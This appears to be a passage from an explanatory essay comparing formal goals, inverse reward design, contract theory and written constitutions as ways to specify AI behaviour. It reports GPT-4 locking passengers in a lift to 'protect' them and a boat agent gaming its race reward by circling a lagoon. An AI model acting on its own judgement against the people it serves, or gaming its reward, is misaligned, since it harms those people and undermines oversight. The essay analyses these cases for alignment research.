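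*Orthogonal's formal-goal alignment theory of change* explains that the organisation works backwards from a good outcome. It looks first for a goal that would still be good if a very capable system pursued it without limit, and then for a system that would pursue it. The goal is written in mathematics, rather than as an instruction to do what a thoughtful person would want, because Leake hopes a formula will keep its meaning however the system's concepts change. A more capable system should only get better at estimating what the formula refers to, much as a faster computer can find more digits of π.

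QACI uses files to try to make grounding easier. According to Orthogonal, even "maximise diamonds" is harder to formalise than QACI, because someone would have to define a diamond in terms of physics, and the definition would have to remain valid after new discoveries. A file is a string of ones and zeros, so a formula can state it exactly. The formula still has to find that string in a mathematical description of the world and identify the answer it caused. In *formalizing the QACI alignment formal-goal*, Leake and Persson set out how this might work.

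Many descriptions of the world could contain the same string, so the formula needs a way to choose among them. *a rough sketch of formal aligned AI using QACI* uses a measure of simplicity based on Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces a given output. This measure plays a similar role to David Lewis's preference for less arbitrary groupings, which he used to exclude Putnam's unintended models. It is much less clear whether the measure would reliably pick out the right file in the right world.

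QACI leaves the questions about values to an imagined version of one person, and Orthogonal accepts that this gives the person great power. QACI also requires whoever writes the formula to define exactly what "would have answered" means. If they make a mistake, or the imagined person reasons badly, nobody in the real world has the authority to overrule the result unless the imagined answer allows it. Other proposals that rely on a formula avoid this problem by not treating the formula as final.

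### The written reward as evidence

A reward function may work well in every situation its designer thought about and badly in a new one. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) therefore propose that an AI system treat the written reward as evidence about the reward the designer intended.

In their main example, Alice wants a robot to reach a target quickly and stay off the grass. Suppose, with invented numbers, that she gives it 20 points for reaching the target and subtracts 1 for each square of dirt it crosses and 3 for each square of grass. She tests it on a map with only dirt and grass. Later the robot encounters lava. Her formula doesn't mention lava, so crossing it subtracts nothing.

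The direct route crosses two squares of dirt and one of lava, and scores 20 − 2 = 18. A detour over six squares of dirt scores 20 − 6 = 14, so a robot that takes the formula literally drives into the lava.

Inverse reward design starts by considering which intentions could have led Alice to write this formula for that map. It assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the settings they have in mind:

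P(written reward | intended reward) ∝ exp(β × V)

V is how good the resulting behaviour would be in the training environment, judged by the intended reward, and β represents the designer's skill at writing rewards. If Alice had really preferred grass to dirt, her formula would have produced poor behaviour on the training map, so the robot gives that possibility a low probability. But the map had no lava, so V is the same whether she would have wanted lava to count as +10, 0 or −10. If these values were equally likely before the robot saw her formula, they are equally likely afterwards.

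| Intended value of lava | Direct route | Detour |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | 28 | 14 |
| 0 | 18 | 14 |
| −10 | 8 | 14 |

An uncertain robot that maximised its average score would still take the direct route, which averages 18. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead make the robot choose the plan with the best worst case. It therefore takes the detour, which scores 14 at worst, compared with 8 for the direct route.

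In tests on simulated maps where lava covered 5% of the ground, the method steered the robot away from lava much more often than the literal reading did. It worked even when the robot had no lava detector and received only raw sensor readings. It did much worse when a classifier had first labelled each square as dirt, grass or target. The classifier had to give lava one of those labels, which discarded some of the evidence that the square was unfamiliar.

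This is a mathematical form of charitable interpretation. The robot assumes that Alice understood the map in front of her, just as Davidson's interpreter assumes that the man who admires a "yawl" can see the boat in front of him. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare the robot's reasoning to ordinary conversation. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually infers that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant "all" would have said so.

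The robot interprets while it acts, so Alice doesn't have to think of lava, but someone must still supply the range of values she might have intended. If the worst candidate value in the example had been −3, the direct route would have scored at least 15 and the robot would have crossed the lava. The method also makes the robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good, such as a giant pot of gold.

The problem is more serious when a designer misjudges the training environment. In OpenAI's boat race, the boat learned during training to circle a lagoon. If the system assumed its designers had that race in mind, it would take the circling as evidence of what they wanted.

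When the candidates conflict, the robot could ask a person. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) develops this idea by having the system ask its designer to compare possible reward functions. As with TiCoder's questions about programs, the person only has to make a small judgement, but the system has to work out which question to ask.

### A vase in the way

Alice's robot had only her formula and a map to go on, while a person with the same job would have known much more. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield, 2018) compares a robot and a worker that both have to carry boxes across a room. The robot's reward and the worker's contract mention only boxes. When a vase of water stands in the way, the robot knocks it over, but the worker walks round it.

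The worker does so for much the same reasons as the builder who fits a kitchen without blocking the back door. Courts and community customs add implied terms to a written contract, and even one that looks complete depends on them. When someone promises to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200, neither side expects delivery if a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or payment if the peas are rotten.

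Economists have studied why contracts leave things out, and Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield match most of the reasons to faults in reward functions. People can't think of every situation, and writing terms for the ones they foresee takes time. Courts can't verify some conditions, just as some goals can't be trained with current methods. People may also leave a gap deliberately, because a judge who knows what happened can fill it better than they could in advance. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield conclude that badly specified rewards are "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable".

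Economists have shown that strongly rewarding a measurable task can worsen performance on tasks that nobody can measure. For example, a school that pays teachers by test scores may get more test practice and less creative problem-solving. For the same reason, a designer might reward a self-driving car only weakly for speed if a strong reward would make it less considerate to other drivers.

Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield think the robot needs to be able to consult norms from outside its reward and work out how they apply. They do not think designers could solve the problem by programming a community's norms into the robot. For example, the worker should probably break the vase if the boxes contain urgent medical equipment, but perhaps not if the vase is sacred to the patients who need the equipment.

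For human workers, interpretation happens at two points. The worker predicts what other people would consider reasonable, and a court or an employer can respond afterwards if the prediction is wrong. The 2018 proposal was a research agenda, and machines then had very little information about human norms. Current language models have far more, which has made it practical to direct them the way people direct one another.

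### Constitutions for language models

Anthropic developed Constitutional AI, a method for training models on written principles. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (He, Nadeem and colleagues, 2025) explains its original form. A model drafts answers to potentially harmful requests. A copy criticises each answer using a principle chosen at random, and the first model revises it. Later, a model judges which of two answers better follows a principle, and its judgements become the training signal. People write the principles, but a model interprets them thousands of times during training, and the finished model continues to interpret in every conversation.

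Early principles were short, such as an instruction to prefer answers that a wise, ethical and polite person would give. In January 2026 Anthropic published a much longer constitution for its model Claude, which mainly explains the reasons for the behaviour the company wants. It contains a few absolute prohibitions and leaves most other decisions to judgement. Where the text is unclear, Anthropic wants Claude to choose the reading that makes the document most coherent, given its wording and the company's explanations and broader intentions.

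OpenAI has a similar document, the Model Spec. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) calls it a "formal framework for model behavior", but "formal" here means official, since the document is in English. In October 2026 the company reorganised it around five values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Models are to serve what people value, within limits that OpenAI sets and under human oversight. An instruction is ordinarily the clearest signal of what someone values. OpenAI also removed much of the detailed style guidance, because it thinks more capable models need judgement in cases that instructions don't cover.

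This treats an instruction much as inverse reward design treats a reward, but the model has no equation relating instructions to intentions and has to rely on what it has learned about people. Because of the word "ordinarily", the model must also decide when an instruction is a poor guide.

### When readers of a principle disagree

He and colleagues illustrate the danger with a conversation in which GPT-4 controlled a lift under Isaac Asimov's Three Laws of Robotics. The first law forbids a robot to injure a human being or, through inaction, allow one to come to harm. Passengers had told GPT-4 that a deadly virus had put the city under lockdown. When a couple who seemed unaware of this asked for the lobby, GPT-4 locked them in the lift to protect them. It later let them out on the grounds that keeping them in might now do more harm.

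To measure such problems, He and colleagues rewrote 56 principles from an earlier constitution for Claude as rules. Five openly available models then judged whether answers in real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one judge disagreed with the others in more than half the conversations. This happened in more than 85% of conversations for two of those rules, one on universal equality and one on desiring only humanity's benefit.

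The rewriting may have made disagreement more likely because it turned comparisons between two answers into requirements for a single answer. For example, "choose the response that most supports freedom" became "your response must support freedom". A judge can often tell which of two answers supports freedom more, but it is hard to say whether a single answer about cooking satisfies the rewritten principle. The judges were also fairly small models, and larger ones might agree more.

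The researchers then borrowed from the rules that courts use to interpret statutes. They told all five judges to read a rule narrowly, by its words, or broadly, by its purpose, or to follow one of ten more specific legal principles. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for yes-or-no verdicts is 0 when all five judges agree, 0.72 when one dissents and 0.97 when they split three to two. On the five rules that had caused the most disagreement, entropy was highest or nearly highest when the judges had no instructions about interpretation. The effect of the instructions varied by rule. Many reduced disagreement over "minimize assumptions about the user", but only a few did so for the rule about humanity's benefit.

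He and colleagues also had a model rewrite ambiguous rules until simulated readers agreed more, much as a government agency issues detailed regulations under a vague statute. They report that both methods made judgements significantly more consistent. Consistency helps training because contradictory judgements give a model a confused signal. But it doesn't show that the shared reading is right, since five judges who all read a rule too narrowly would still score a perfect 0.

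In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for disagreement on a much larger scale. They generated more than 300,000 requests that set one reasonable value against another. In one, a user asks for a paragraph assuring a company's board, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve its IT costs. The researchers scored the answers of 12 models from 0 to 6 by how strongly they favoured each value. The models diverged substantially in more than 70,000 cases.

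The 12 models came from four companies, so some of the divergence presumably reflects different principles rather than different readings of the same ones. Zhang and colleagues therefore also tested five OpenAI models against the Model Spec of the time, which OpenAI had trained all five to follow. Three AI judges received the whole document and decided whether each answer complied. Any two judges agreed only about 70% of the time. Agreement among all three was 0.42, on a scale where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

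The results depend heavily on how one combines these judges' verdicts. Of the requests on which the OpenAI models disagreed most, a majority of judges found a problem with all five models' answers for 9.7%. If one judge's objection was enough, the figure rose to 49.4%. Judges' mistakes may explain some of the gap, but Zhang and colleagues found that much of the judges' disagreement came from interpreting the principles differently.

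Very different answers also often passed. When Zhang and colleagues sampled requests that had divided the 12 models, all five OpenAI models complied in 39.3% of cases, although their approaches could vary widely. Accepting such different answers isn't necessarily a fault, since a formal specification can also accept many programs.

These requests were designed to be difficult, so the percentages don't show how often principles conflict in ordinary use. Both companies have since revised their documents and models. But principles can still conflict or leave a case open. *Mind the Gap* (2026), citing Buyl and colleagues, observes that annotators and training algorithms then have considerable discretion over which answers to rank higher.

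### Auditability and flexibility

Ammann argues that an explicit specification has an advantage over a constitution because different people can audit it, whereas it isn't clear how a constitution affects a model's behaviour. This is only partly right, because anyone who reads English can object to a sentence in Claude's constitution, but far fewer people can notice what is missing from a formula. Participants in the capture-the-flag experiments often failed to notice such omissions.

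Formal goals do make behaviour easier to check. Once people have accepted a formula, software can compare a system's behaviour with it and get the same answer every time, at least within the world model. Zhang's judges all had the same English text and still often disagreed on whether an answer complied. An outside auditor checking whether a company's model follows its published principles would face the same difficulty.

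English is more useful when something unexpected happens. A model that understands why a rule exists can notice that the rule doesn't suit the case, as the worker did with the vase. The same freedom to interpret allowed GPT-4 to lock two people in a lift. Developers can correct a misreading by changing the text or adding examples and retraining the model, but they have to discover it first, and by then the model may have repeated it in many conversations.

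Lawmakers face a similar choice between precise rules and broad standards. He et al. point out that broad standards work in law partly because of the institutions around them. Courts follow precedents and explain their decisions, higher courts correct them, and legislators can amend a statute that judges keep misreading. AI developers could copy some of these practices, for example by publishing how their models should resolve disputed cases, but current training methods have little that corresponds to an appeal.

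A developer can also use formal language for one part of a system and English for another. ARIA's cybersecurity projects aim, among other things, to contain AI agents. If engineers proved that an agent could not reach any computer outside its own test environment, they could still give it instructions in English. The proof would not show whether the agent had understood them, but an agent that misread them would have fewer ways to do damage.
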